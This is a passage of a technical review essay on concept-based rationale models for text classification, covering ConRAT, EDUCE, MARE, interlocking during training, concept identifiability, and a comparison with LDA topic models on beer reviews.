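Antognini and Faltings paired the five concepts with the five aspects by hand, choosing from 120 possible pairings. If they used the annotated reviews to choose, the scores would be too high, though probably not by much, because one pairing has to work for all 994 reviews. A cleaner test would use half of the annotated reviews to choose the pairing and the other half to calculate the scores.

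It matters more that they knew in advance how many aspects there were. They also tried different numbers of concepts, always keeping five:

| Snippet length | Concepts trained | Label accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 5 | 90.95% | 0.490 | 0.376 | 0.414 |
| 20 words | 10 | 91.35% | 0.500 | 0.420 | 0.449 |
| 20 words | 20 | 90.24% | 0.378 | 0.312 | 0.328 |
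| 10 words | 5 | 89.64% | 0.476 | 0.192 | 0.269 |
| 10 words | 10 | 91.25% | 0.481 | 0.201 | 0.280 |
| 10 words | 20 | 91.05% | 0.357 | 0.148 | 0.207 |

ConRAT with five concepts needs no pruning and still averages higher than any rival at the same length, so its lead does not depend on pruning. With 20 concepts, however, it falls behind InvRAT at both lengths. Antognini and Faltings suggest that several of the 20 concepts cover the beer aspects and overlap, so that pruning removes useful concepts and keeps less relevant ones.

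Label accuracy hardly changes when the model has too many concepts. Going from ten concepts to 20 lowers F1 by about a quarter, but lowers accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points at 20 words and 0.2 at ten words. Someone using ConRAT on hospital complaints or legal decisions, without annotated documents or a known number of themes, would struggle to tell that 20 concepts were too many.

### Guessing the aspect from a snippet

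Antognini and Faltings also ran a study on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants were native English speakers with a good record on earlier jobs. Each saw a snippet with the rest of the review hidden, and guessed which of the five aspects it described and whether the opinion was positive or negative. An answer was correct only if both guesses were right, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The study used 100 reviews for each combination of aspect, model and snippet length (10 or 20 words), for a total of 5,000 snippets.

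ConRAT had the highest success rate, followed by InvRAT. For all models, participants made the most mistakes on aroma and palate. Antognini and Faltings think people may confuse these with taste, which seems likely, since "lots of lemons and apples" could describe a smell or a flavor.

This study avoids some of the problems with F1. A snippet doesn't lose points for leaving out most of a long passage, and the participants' guesses are an independent check on how concepts were paired with aspects. If a slot often mixed aroma with taste, many guesses would be wrong.

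But the participants chose from a list of five names. They might not have come up with "palate" on their own, and someone using ConRAT on a new subject would have no list. That person would, however, see many snippets from the same slot together, which could make a concept easier to recognize than it was in this study.

### Praise and criticism in Amazon reviews

On Amazon reviews, ConRAT had no teacher and used 30-word snippets. With a single concept, it reached a rationale F1 of 0.413 for the side of the review that agrees with the label. Among the other models, RNP-3P reached 0.360, InvRAT 0.324, RNP 0.238 and Intro-3P 0.162.

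This result is weak evidence about concepts, because with only one snippet ConRAT is an ordinary rationale model. The regularisers have no pairs of snippets to compare, and the sum has only one term. ConRAT differs from RNP here mainly in its selector and training details. The two models have the same label accuracy, 75.5%, yet their F1 scores differ by 0.175. If such similar models can differ this much, the gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 on beer reviews are hard to trust, especially since Antognini and Faltings do not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

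The comparison with CAR is more relevant because both models have to find two passages. ConRAT was trained with six concepts, and the two that overlapped least were kept.

| Model | Label accuracy | F1, agreeing side | F1, opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAR | 73.6% | 0.242 | 0.322 |
| ConRAT, six concepts | 75.4% | 0.366 | 0.236 |
| ConRAT, four concepts | 75.3% | 0.339 | 0.216 |

ConRAT is better at finding evidence for the label, while CAR is better at finding evidence against it, which its training explicitly rewards. ConRAT's training has no such reward, so it is mildly encouraging that one of its concepts still partly captures opposing evidence. A person reading a favorable review would probably name the complaints as a separate theme, but ConRAT often misses them.

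### EDUCE on beer reviews

Bouchacourt and Denoyer tested EDUCE on 260,000 beer reviews. Their model learned to predict five ratings at once, for the four aspects and the overall impression, so its concepts had much more guidance than ConRAT's. They trained it with ten concepts and measured what percentage of the words selected for each concept came from sentences about each aspect. These are six of the ten concepts from their best training run:

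| Concept | Example snippet | Closest aspect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | beautiful golden-amber color | Appearance | 97% |
| 3 | aroma is quite hoppy with big citrus | Aroma | 92% |
| 2 | smooth and just velvety on the | Palate | 78% |
| 9 | mouthfeel is wonderful | Palate | 68% |
| 0 | coffee and chocolate flavors | Aroma | 56% |
| 4 | 12 ounce bottle acquired in a trade | Appearance | 45% |

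The learned concepts match appearance and aroma very closely. Two concepts match palate, but none matches taste, even though the model was trained on taste ratings. The closest is concept 0, with 41% of its words in sentences about taste. Concept 4 covers bottle sizes, vintages and other opening remarks. Its precision for appearance may come from reviewers who mention the bottle and the pour in the same sentence.

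The remaining four concepts mostly contain general praise, such as "enjoyed this beer", or remarks on how easy the beer is to drink. They may fit the "overall" aspect, which this test left out.

EDUCE's 97% can't be compared directly with ConRAT's 58% for appearance, because EDUCE had the appearance ratings, chose its own snippet lengths, and had its best match picked from ten concepts. The 97% also comes from the most successful of several runs. Predicting from presence scores also reduced accuracy somewhat. EDUCE's mean squared error was 0.0119 on ratings scaled from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0089 for a network that read the full text.

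EDUCE did worse when it learned from one aspect's ratings at a time. Of the words it selected, 81% came from the right sentences for appearance, 79% for aroma and 50% for palate. Lei and colleagues had reached 96%, 95% and 80%, and a later rationale model by Bastings, Aziz and Titov reached 98%, 97% and 90%.

EDUCE selected only 4% to 5% of the text, while the other two models selected 7% to 14%. High precision should be easier with fewer words, so selecting too much text does not explain EDUCE's lower scores. It probably scored lower because it had to learn ten concepts for a single aspect, which left room for concepts like the one for bottle sizes. Bouchacourt and Denoyer acknowledge that these results are less convincing than those of models designed for the task.

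### What models with aspect labels can reach

*MARE* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) predicts and explains appearance, aroma and palate with a single model. It starts from BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. MARE adds an extra token for each aspect at the front of the review and compares every word with these tokens to determine which aspects it belongs to, which may be several or none. Words then exchange information only with words of the same aspect. The aspect's extra token collects the result, and MARE predicts the label from it. If a review never mentions palate, MARE can select no words for it, so it doesn't need a separate presence score.

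Keeping the aspects apart was essential. In a version that separated them less strictly, F1 for palate fell from 0.820 to 0.039.

On reviews chosen to have less correlated ratings, MARE reached an F1 of 0.925 for appearance, 0.920 for aroma and 0.820 for palate. Jiang and colleagues also tested MARE on ordinary, correlated reviews, which are closer to ConRAT's data. The table compares results when models select about a tenth of the text, or roughly a 20-word snippet.

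| Model | Labels used | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRAT | Overall | 0.553 | 0.336 | 0.323 | 0.404 |
| InvRAT, according to Antognini and Faltings | One per aspect | 0.496 | 0.269 | 0.241 | 0.335 |
| InvRAT, according to Jiang and colleagues | One per aspect | 0.362 | 0.401 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| MARE | One per aspect | 0.764 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 0.774 |

The two papers prepared the data differently, so the comparison is rough. With the figures from Jiang and colleagues, ConRAT's lead over InvRAT on these three aspects shrinks from 0.069 to 0.018. MARE scores much higher than both, and more than twice as high as ConRAT on aroma and palate.

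Part of MARE's advantage comes from the labels for each aspect, and part from selecting words freely instead of in one block. Handling the aspects together seems to matter less. YOFO, an earlier BERT model that deletes words in a similar way but handles one aspect at a time, averaged 0.865 on the less correlated reviews, compared with MARE's 0.888.

BERT alone doesn't explain the difference either. Liu and colleagues report that the standard method of Lei and colleagues gets an F1 of 0.200 for appearance with BERT and 0.488 with a small recurrent network.

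MARE's explanations are also less strict than ConRAT's. MARE starts deleting words only at layer 9, after the earlier layers have mixed information from the whole review into every word. The high F1 shows that MARE finds the right passages, but the rest of the review can still influence its predictions.

In a 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on one aspect's labels at a time and added an attacker to the standard method. The attacker selects words that make the predictor give the wrong label, and the predictor learns to treat those words as uninformative. With about 10% of the text selected, this raised F1 from 0.488 to 0.578 for appearance, from 0.637 to 0.666 for aroma, and from 0.587 to 0.620 for palate.

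*Breaking Free from MMI* selects the words that the network responds to most strongly. It reports scores of 0.727 for appearance and 0.687 for aroma with about 15% of words selected. Combining this method with the usual training objective raised the scores to 0.752 and 0.713. These networks are the same general kind as ConRAT's, so older technology alone doesn't explain ConRAT's lower scores.

Labels define the aspects for these later models, so their results show how well a model can locate a theme that people have named in advance. ConRAT has to discover the aspects itself, which is harder.

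All of the beer scores also depend on the same annotated reviews, which are overwhelmingly favorable. Jiang and colleagues count 923 reviews that are positive about appearance and 13 that are negative, and for palate 785 and 20. A model's concepts could therefore make no sense in negative reviews and barely lower its F1, even though half of the reviews ConRAT trained on were negative.

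## Can the overall label alone determine the concepts?

ConRAT learns only from the text of each beer review and a label saying whether the overall rating was positive or negative. Its concepts still match the five aspects to some extent. Either the label constrains the concepts more than it seems to, or something else shapes them.

### Two ratings that always agree

Suppose every review in a collection has one sentence about aroma, one about taste and one about the bottle. The reviewers like both the aroma and the taste or neither, and the overall label is positive if they like them. A model has two slots and puts one sentence in each. It can predict every label correctly in at least five ways:

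| Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Does an overlap penalty rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Aroma | Taste | No |
| Taste | Aroma | No |
| Aroma in half the reviews, taste in the others | The reverse | No |
| Aroma | Aroma | Yes |
| Aroma | Bottle | No |

The second row is harmless because the order of the slots doesn't matter. In the third row, neither slot has a stable meaning. In the last row, the model never finds taste and gives the bottle a contribution of zero. The label loss is the same in all five cases. ConRAT's diversity penalty might even favor the last one, since remarks about bottles probably have less in common with remarks about aroma than remarks about taste do.

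Real ratings don't agree this closely. Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 63.5% between the ratings in a beer review, with the highest, 79.1%, between taste and overall. *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (Antognini, Musat and Faltings, 2019) reports an average of 71.8% among the four aspects of beer and 63.0% among five aspects of hotels.

The label loss favors finding both concepts if they sometimes disagree. Suppose aroma and taste agree in 90% of reviews, which is a correlation of 0.8 if good and bad are equally common. When they disagree, the overall label is equally likely to be good or bad. A model that uses both snippets can reach an average loss of 0.07, while a model that uses only one can't get below 0.20. But both models reach 95% accuracy, so tuning for accuracy, as Antognini and Faltings did with ConRAT, wouldn't distinguish them.

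The reviewer's closing remark makes things worse. If it always matches the label, the label loss no longer constrains the other slots.

### Do several concepts protect against spurious correlations?

A spurious correlation is a link in the data between certain words and a label, where the words are not the reason for the label. For example, a model that predicts the aroma label relies on one when it selects praise for the taste. Antognini and Faltings blame such correlations for competing models' mistakes and write that ConRAT reduces the problem "by considering multiple concepts simultaneously".

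The toy case supports only part of this. If the label is the overall rating, praise for the taste is a good reason for it, so selecting taste is no longer a mistake. That advantage comes from using a different label and would also help a model with one concept. Using several concepts adds the overlap penalty, which rules out the fourth row of the table but not the third or the fifth. A direct test would be to train ConRAT on collections with weaker and stronger correlations between ratings, but Antognini and Faltings used only one collection of beer reviews.

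Antognini and colleagues (2019) instead trained one model on ratings for every aspect. The model estimates how likely each word is to belong to each aspect or to none. This suits words like "room" in "The room was large, clean, and close to the beach", which relates to the room, its cleanliness and its location. Aspect ratings would not help in the toy case, though. If aroma and taste always have the same rating, the model can still swap the sentences.

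### How poor snippets lock themselves in

Even when better snippets would lower the loss, training may not find them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call one reason for this interlocking. It develops in a few steps:

1. Early in training, the generator happens to select uninformative sentences.
2. The predictor sees only those sentences and learns to get what it can from them.
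3. When the generator tries a better sentence, the predictor handles it badly, because it has never learned from sentences of that kind.
4. The loss goes up, so training pushes the generator back to the poor sentences.

Their example has two sentences, of which A is more informative than B. These are the losses:

| | Predictor adapted to A | Predictor adapted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects A | 1 | 10 |
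| Generator selects B | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1. But if the generator selects B and the predictor has adapted to B, the loss is 2. Switching only the generator to A raises it to 10, and switching only the predictor raises it to 20.

Yu and colleagues trace this to the shape of the loss. Let π be the generator's selection probabilities, θ the predictor's weights, and L(π, θ) the average loss. With the best predictor for each π, the loss is

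L\*(π) = min over θ of L(π, θ)

For a fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the probabilities. If the generator mixes two policies π₁ and π₂ in proportions β and 1 − β, then for any θ

L(βπ₁ + (1 − β)π₂, θ) = βL(π₁, θ) + (1 − β)L(π₂, θ) ≥ βL\*(π₁) + (1 − β)L\*(π₂)

The inequality holds because no predictor, including the best one for the mixture, can beat the best predictor for π₁ on π₁ or the best predictor for π₂ on π₂. L\* is therefore concave, meaning that its graph between any two policies never dips below the straight line joining them.

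In the example, let p be the probability of selecting A, and suppose the two predictors in the table are the only ones possible. With whichever predictor is better at each p, the loss is 2 at p = 0, rises to 7.3 at p = 2/3, and falls to 1 at p = 1. Gradient descent that starts near p = 0 would have to increase the loss before reaching the better solution, so it stays near p = 0.

Concavity doesn't guarantee such a hill, since a straight line is also concave. For example, a predictor with a loss of 1 on A and 2 on B gives a total loss of 2 − p, which falls steadily as p increases. Interlocking therefore requires either that no predictor can handle both kinds of sentence well or that the predictor hasn't yet had the chance to learn.

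To provoke interlocking, Yu and colleagues first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review. That sentence usually describes appearance, and it contains the right passage for palate in just 0.2% of the test reviews. After 20 rounds, they trained the method of Lei and colleagues on palate ratings as usual. It selected the first sentence in every test review, and its rationale F1 was 0.006, compared with 0.510 without the first-sentence training. Accuracy fell much less, from 83.8% to 75.6%. Remarks about appearance seem to predict the palate rating fairly well, so training on the label did little to push the model toward selecting other sentences.

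Signs of interlocking also appear in ordinary training. In the first six or seven rounds, the model for palate chose remarks about the overall impression and remarks about aroma in more than 20% of reviews each.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that takes in the whole review, weighting each part by the generator's probabilities. The generator learns from this second predictor, which receives at least a little input from every part, and an extra loss term keeps the two predictors' outputs close. On ordinary beer reviews, F1 rose from 0.659 to 0.700 for aroma and from 0.510 to 0.580 for palate, but hardly changed for appearance. A2R did not recover from the worst starting point on palate either.

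The concavity argument extends to ConRAT. ConRAT draws the start of each snippet independently, so the average loss is linear in one slot's probabilities when the other slots' probabilities are fixed. But its predictor processes all the snippets with the same network. If slot 2 has often selected remarks about taste, the predictor can already use such remarks when slot 1 selects one. The risk is greatest for passages that no slot has selected. Nobody has measured how often this happens in ConRAT.

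### Correlations that the generator creates

Both problems so far depend on correlations in the reviews. A generator can also create correlations that the reviews do not contain. Liu and colleagues show this with a model that learned to use a full stop as a sign of praise.

For example, take 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, with a remark about the bottle in 40 of each. The remark is useless for predicting the label. Now suppose the generator happens to select it in 30 of the positive reviews and 10 of the negative ones. Among the selected remarks, 75% come from positive reviews. If Y is the label, T the remark and g the generator, then

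P(Y = positive | T) = 0.5, but P(Y = positive | T, g) = 0.75

The predictor sees only the selected remarks, so it learns to treat remarks about the bottle as a sign of a positive review. This rewards the generator for selecting them in more of the positive reviews, so the two networks reinforce each other's mistake, as in interlocking.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues use an attacker network to find words that mislead the predictor, then train the predictor to give 50/50 predictions on those words. On beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often under ordinary training but only about half the time with the remedy, which is close to chance. Rationale F1 for the service aspect of hotel reviews rose from 0.335 to 0.471.

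Liu and colleagues' analysis treats a review as one real reason for the label plus several irrelevant patterns. This fits a single rating better than a sum of concepts, where a review can contain real reasons on both sides. If a negative review praises the foam, the attacker can select that praise, and the predictor will learn to give it less weight. Liu and colleagues prove that the predictor should still give real praise a probability of at least 0.75 of being positive, assuming such praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In ConRAT, however, giving less weight to such passages would weaken the terms for real praise and criticism, which the sum is supposed to weigh against each other.

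### Learning concepts without the label

In *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification*, Li, Antognini and Faltings (2022) tried to prevent interlocking in a model with several concepts. Like ConRAT, their model selects five passages, classifies each one and adds up the results, and the only document label it uses is the overall one. However, its passages can vary in length.

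The main addition is a contrastive loss. An encoder turns each passage i into a vector zᵢ. For two passages i and j from the same slot, the loss is

−log [ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ · z_l / τ) ]

where the sum runs over every passage l in the batch except i. The temperature τ is 0.07. The loss is low if passages from the same slot have similar vectors and passages from different slots do not. The slot number serves as the label, so the calculation needs no information from the reviewer.

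Suppose there are two reviews and two slots, and the dot product of two passages is 0.9 if they are about the same aspect and 0.1 otherwise. If slot 1 holds aroma in both reviews, the loss for an aroma passage is almost zero. If the slots are swapped in the second review, the loss rises to about 11.4. The contrastive loss therefore rules out the third row of the toy table, which ConRAT's penalties allow.

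Training has three stages:

1. The whole model trains on the label loss and the contrastive loss together. The label loss dominates.
2. Li and colleagues reset the generator and freeze the predictor, which includes the encoder. The generator then learns from the contrastive loss alone.
3. They freeze the generator, and the predictor trains on both losses again.

In the second stage, the generator is no longer penalized for choosing good passages that the predictor handles badly. But if the second stage produces poor passages, the third can't correct them.

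They compared this with training on the label loss alone and on the contrastive loss alone. In the long setting, every word belongs to one of the five passages, and passages in the annotated reviews average 25 words. In the short setting, they average 19 to 21 words. The table gives the rationale F1 scores.

| Setting | Training | Appearance | Aroma | Palate | Taste | Overall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
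| Long | Label only | 0.577 | 0.370 | 0.267 | 0.292 | 0.614 | 0.424 |
| Long | Contrastive only | 0.620 | 0.431 | 0.207 | 0.387 | 0.607 | 0.450 |
| Long | Three stages | 0.635 | 0.416 | 0.263 | 0.260 | 0.709 | 0.456 |
| Short | Label only | 0.370 | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.332 | 0.269 | 0.344 |
| Short | Contrastive only | 0.589 | 0.414 | 0.208 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.361 |
| Short | Three stages | 0.598 | 0.481 | 0.287 | 0.275 | 0.683 | 0.465 |

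The five scores for label-only training in the short setting average 0.300, not the printed 0.344, so either the average or one of the scores must be wrong. Three-stage training brings a large improvement in either case, and accuracy falls only from 90.9% to 90.6%. Part of the improvement may have another cause, because the short three-stage model spends its first stage in the long setting. Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

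They also matched slots to aspects by choosing the ordering with the highest F1. They cite ConRAT for this practice, so Antognini and Faltings probably chose their pairing the same way.

Contrastive training alone gives the most informative result. It uses no ratings, yet its average F1 is higher than that of label-only training in both settings. In the short setting, its F1 is also slightly above the 0.348 that InvRAT reached with 20-word snippets and a separate rating for each aspect, although the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison.

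On the four aspects other than overall, contrastive training averages an F1 of 0.411 in the long setting and 0.391 in the short one, while three-stage training averages 0.394 and 0.410. Adding the labels therefore makes no consistent difference on these aspects. In the short setting, most of three-stage training's advantage comes from the overall aspect, where F1 rises from 0.243 to 0.683. The label seems mainly to help the model find the sentence that states the verdict.

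The concepts probably come largely from the reviews themselves. Beer reviewers tend to cover the same aspects in the same order, with a separate vocabulary for each, and passages that follow these divisions are easy to tell apart. The word vectors, which come from Wikipedia, also contain some information about which words are related, and Li and colleagues set the number of concepts to five. Neither they nor Antognini and Faltings report a baseline that cuts each review into equal pieces.

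The contrastive loss does not favor passages that matter to the overall label. A concept for bottle sizes, or for EDUCE's snippets that start with "is a", could lower the loss just as well. The loss worked on beer reviews because the most regular divisions in the text happen to be the ones people care about.

### What a label can identify in theory

In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) describe document labels as weak supervision for concepts and warn that developers have no control over what such models learn. Other researchers have tried to determine when a label is enough. A set of concepts is identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly learns the same ones, apart from trivial differences such as their order.

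In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study models that infer concepts from an input and a label from the concepts. They define a joint reasoning shortcut as a model that predicts every training label correctly with the wrong concepts, the wrong final step, or both. In their main example, the label is whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. A model can predict this perfectly by detecting only whether each digit is odd, so it never has to tell a 3 from a 7. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts if the model is given the rule for the final step. If it has to learn the rule as well, as EDUCE and ConRAT do, there are about 100,000.

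The same counting works for beer. Suppose aroma and taste are each good or bad, the label is positive only if both are good, and the model learns two yes-or-no concepts. The numbers of shortcuts are:

| Reviews in the collection | Each concept can depend on both aspects | Each concept depends on one aspect of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Aroma and taste always agree | 760 | 44 |
| All four combinations occur | 208 | 0 |

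Bortolotti and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if the count is zero, every model with the best possible fit has the right concepts. The bottom right cell shows how snippets could help, since a slot that receives only the aroma sentence can't mix in the taste. But the count assumes that each slot already holds the right sentence, and ConRAT has to learn which sentence that is. The collection must also contain reviews that rate the two aspects differently.

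The theorem has three assumptions. The first is that the input unambiguously reveals the true concepts. Beer reviews often don't, since some remarks fit both aroma and taste, and some reviewers rate the palate without mentioning it. The second is that the concepts fully determine the label, but two people with the same opinions of a beer's aroma and taste may still give it different overall ratings. The third, roughly, is that a model can't improve its prediction by hedging between two sets of concepts. EDUCE should satisfy this, because it draws definite presence scores, and an average of two probabilities is never higher than the larger one. ConRAT fits the framework less well, because its predictor also reads the words in each snippet and so receives much more than a few discrete values.

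In their experiments, how well a model recognized two digits depended on the overall label. When the label was the sum of the digits, a model without concept labels had F1 scores of 0.98 for predicting the sum and 0.99 for recognizing the digits. When the label was only whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90 for the label and 0.09 for the digits. The self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which is closer to ConRAT, scored 0.99 and 0.49 on this second task. A positive or negative overall label is more like the odd-or-even label than the sum.

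Contrastive training kept the model from merging different digits but did not make its concepts more accurate. This version compared altered copies of the same image instead of using slot numbers, so the result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, but it suggests that their success depended on the regular structure of beer reviews.

Shortcuts also cause errors on unfamiliar combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model on pairs of digits but left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The model scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the kinds left out. For a beer classifier, an unfamiliar combination would be a wonderful aroma with a terrible taste, which is where a reader would most want an explanation.

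Some theoretical results are more encouraging. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) shows that training a classifier can recover the hidden factors behind the data up to a linear transformation, if the factors cluster around a typical point for each class. Recovering them only up to a linear transformation is a serious limitation here, because one concept could be aroma plus taste and another aroma minus taste.

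*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a similar result and adds that it covers only the directions that affect the label, while the others can be arbitrary. With two labels, only the difference between their scores matters, so the result covers a single direction. By this reasoning, the overall label can identify how favorable a review is, but not how the verdict divides into five aspects.

Concepts may also be identifiable without labels. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) reports recovering hidden concepts from observations alone, on synthetic and real data. This fits the label-free result of Li and colleagues, though none of the theories discussed here deals with snippets. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) leaves combining unlabeled data with weak supervision, such as document labels, to future work.

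Bortolotti and colleagues suggest training on several tasks that share the same concepts, since each task rules out some shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that this helps but does not remove every shortcut. Bouchacourt and Denoyer similarly trained EDUCE on five ratings at once, but it still learned no concept for taste. Taste is the aspect most closely correlated with the overall rating, so general praise may have predicted the taste ratings well enough.

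## How does a snippet concept differ from a topic in a topic model?

If ConRAT's concepts come largely from regularities in the reviews, a method that looks only for such regularities might find them too. Topic models are the standard tool for this, and the best known is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced.

A topic in LDA is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. It gives every word a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A topic for dark beers might give "coffee" a probability of 0.03 and "lemon" only 0.001. All documents in a collection share the same K topics, but each document mixes them in its own proportions. LDA describes this with an imaginary procedure for writing a document:

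1. Draw the document's topic proportions, for example 50% of one topic, 8% of another and 42% of a third.
2. For each word, draw a topic according to those proportions.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic.

Nobody writes beer reviews this way, and Blei and colleagues say that they make "no epistemological claims" about topics beyond their usefulness for representing distributions of words. The procedure is useful because it gives a formula for the joint probability of everything in a document:

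p(θ, z, w | α, β) = p(θ | α) × ∏ₙ p(zₙ | θ) p(wₙ | zₙ, β)

- w is the document's words, and wₙ is word number n. The product ∏ₙ runs over all N words.
- θ is the document's topic proportions, which are K numbers that add up to 1.
- zₙ is the topic drawn for word n, and p(zₙ | θ) is simply that topic's proportion.
- β is a table with one row per topic and one column per word in the vocabulary, and p(wₙ | zₙ, β) is the entry for word n in the row of its topic.
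- α is a list of K positive numbers that determines which proportions are likely. p(θ | α) is a Dirichlet distribution, which gives the model its name.

Only the words are known, so their probability is the joint probability summed over all possible topic assignments and integrated over all possible proportions. Fitting LDA means finding the α and β that make the words of the whole collection as probable as possible. An exact calculation is intractable, so Blei and colleagues maximize a lower bound by alternating between two steps. They first hold the topics fixed and estimate each document's proportions and each word's topic. They then recompute the topics, giving a word a high probability in a topic if the first step often assigned it there. Neither step uses the document's label.

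### One review analyzed both ways

The invented review from earlier reads, "Hazy gold with white foam, smells of lemon and grass, a fantastic beer." Researchers usually remove very common words before fitting a topic model, and in this review those are "with", "of", "and" and "a". Suppose LDA has learned three topics from a large collection of reviews, and a person has named them "pale beers", "dark beers" and "general". The numbers in this table are invented.

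| Word | Probability in pale beers | In dark beers | In general | Most likely topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hazy | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.001 | Pale beers (94%) |
| gold | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.002 | Pale beers (92%) |
| white | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.004 | Pale beers (80%) |
| foam | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.030 | General (68%) |
| smells | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.030 | General (81%) |
| lemon | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Pale beers (97%) |
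| grass | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Pale beers (94%) |
| fantastic | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.010 | General (77%) |
| beer | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.060 | General (68%) |

Five words go to pale beers, none to dark beers and four to general. If α is 1 for every topic, LDA in effect adds one word to each count, which gives 6, 1 and 5 out of 12. The topic proportions are therefore about 0.50, 0.08 and 0.42. (This counts each word entirely toward its most likely topic, while LDA would split it.)

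To get the percentages in the last column, we multiply each topic's proportion by the word's probability in that topic, then divide by the sum of these products. For "foam", the products are about 0.0050, 0.0008 and 0.0125, so the general topic's share is 0.0125/0.0183, or 68%.

ConRAT's analysis of the same review, with the invented numbers used earlier, looks like this:

| Concept | Snippet | Presence score | Contribution to "positive" | LDA's topics for the same words |
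|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | gold with white foam | 1 | 1.2 | Pale, pale, general |
| Aroma | smells of lemon and | 1 | 0.6 | General, pale |
| Palate | grass a fantastic beer | 0 | 0 | Pale, general, general |

The contributions add up to a prediction of the label, which LDA's output does not contain.

The two methods also group the words differently. LDA puts "gold" and "lemon" in the same topic, although one describes appearance and the other aroma. I chose the numbers to produce this grouping, but there is also reason to expect it.

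LDA groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. Nearly every beer review covers both appearance and aroma, so these aspects hardly distinguish one review from another, but the style of beer does. Similarly, Blei and McAuliffe (2010) note in *Supervised Topic Models* that predicting a film review's rating depends on words like "excellent" and "terrible", but topics learned from the text alone may correspond to genres.

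### The differences one by one

A topic is a distribution over words, so readers interpret it from a list of its most probable words, such as "lemon, hazy, gold". They interpret a snippet concept from phrases that reviewers wrote. This difference matters when a word has several uses. If a review mentions a "light tan head" and later a "light body", LDA gives both occurrences of "light" the same topic probabilities, because these depend only on the word and the review's topic proportions. ConRAT can put the first "light" in an appearance snippet and the second in a palate snippet.

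LDA is trained to explain the words in a review, while a snippet-concept model is trained to predict the review's label. In LDA, predicting "bottle" well improves the fit as much as predicting "fantastic" well. If "fantastic" and "terrible" both belong to the general topic, replacing one with the other leaves the review's topic proportions unchanged, but a model trained on the label has to tell them apart.

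Topics can still be useful for prediction. Blei and colleagues fitted 50 topics to 8,000 Reuters news stories without using the labels, then trained a standard classifier on the topics alone. It was nearly always at least as accurate as one trained on all 15,818 words. But the labels recorded whether a story was about company earnings, or whether it was about grain. Those are the kind of themes that LDA finds, unlike whether a reviewer liked a beer.

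Topic proportions add up to 1, so one topic can grow only if others shrink. Suppose the reviewer adds six words that all belong to the general topic. The counts become 6, 1 and 11 out of 18, and the share of pale beers falls from 0.50 to 0.33, although the reviewer deleted nothing about pale beers. EDUCE and ConRAT draw each presence score separately, so all concepts can be present at once, or none. But presence scores are cruder than topic proportions, since a 1 does not show whether the reviewer spent five words on aroma or fifty.

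LDA has to assign every remaining word to a topic, including the words in "12 ounce bottle". ConRAT with five ten-word snippets uses at most 50 words, or 27%, of an average beer review. It can leave out the bottle size, but it can also miss a theme that reviewers discuss at length if that theme doesn't help predict the label.

**Word order.** LDA treats a document as a bag of words, so shuffling the words in a review makes no difference to it. In an example from Blei and colleagues, a news story about grants to arts organizations, the model split the words of the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" among several topics. A snippet keeps such a name together. EDUCE gets only part of this advantage because it averages the snippet's word vectors.

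Some of these differences apply to LDA but not to all topic models. Newer methods such as BERTopic and Top2Vec group documents by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) replace LDA's words with small contributions to a document's embedding. They show that, under certain assumptions, fitting this model amounts to training a sparse autoencoder. The model's topic weights are proportions multiplied by an overall strength, so they don't have to add up to 1. But the model still explains the document's embedding rather than a label.

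### What the authors say, and what the methods share

Bouchacourt and Denoyer say EDUCE is related to LDA because both describe documents by a set of consistent themes. They say LDA models how text is generated, while EDUCE looks for concepts relevant to a prediction. Antognini and Faltings draw the same contrast and add that the concepts in their model are snippets instead of word distributions.

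Neither paper includes a topic model in its experiments. One could fit LDA to the beer reviews, assign each sentence to its main topic and compare these assignments with the annotators' labels. Without such a test, it is unclear how much better ConRAT's concepts match the five aspects than ordinary topics would.

The methods also have similarities. In both, the user chooses the number of themes, K, in advance, the model learns them without theme labels, and people name them afterward. Blei and colleagues named the topics they found in 16,000 news stories by looking at the most probable words, much as Bouchacourt and Denoyer named EDUCE's concepts by reading snippets.

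Both kinds of model can also learn the same theme twice. Blei and colleagues warn that fitting can get stuck at solutions where some or all topics are identical. They avoid this by initializing each topic from five different documents, whereas EDUCE and ConRAT add penalties to the training loss.

### Can people make sense of the themes?

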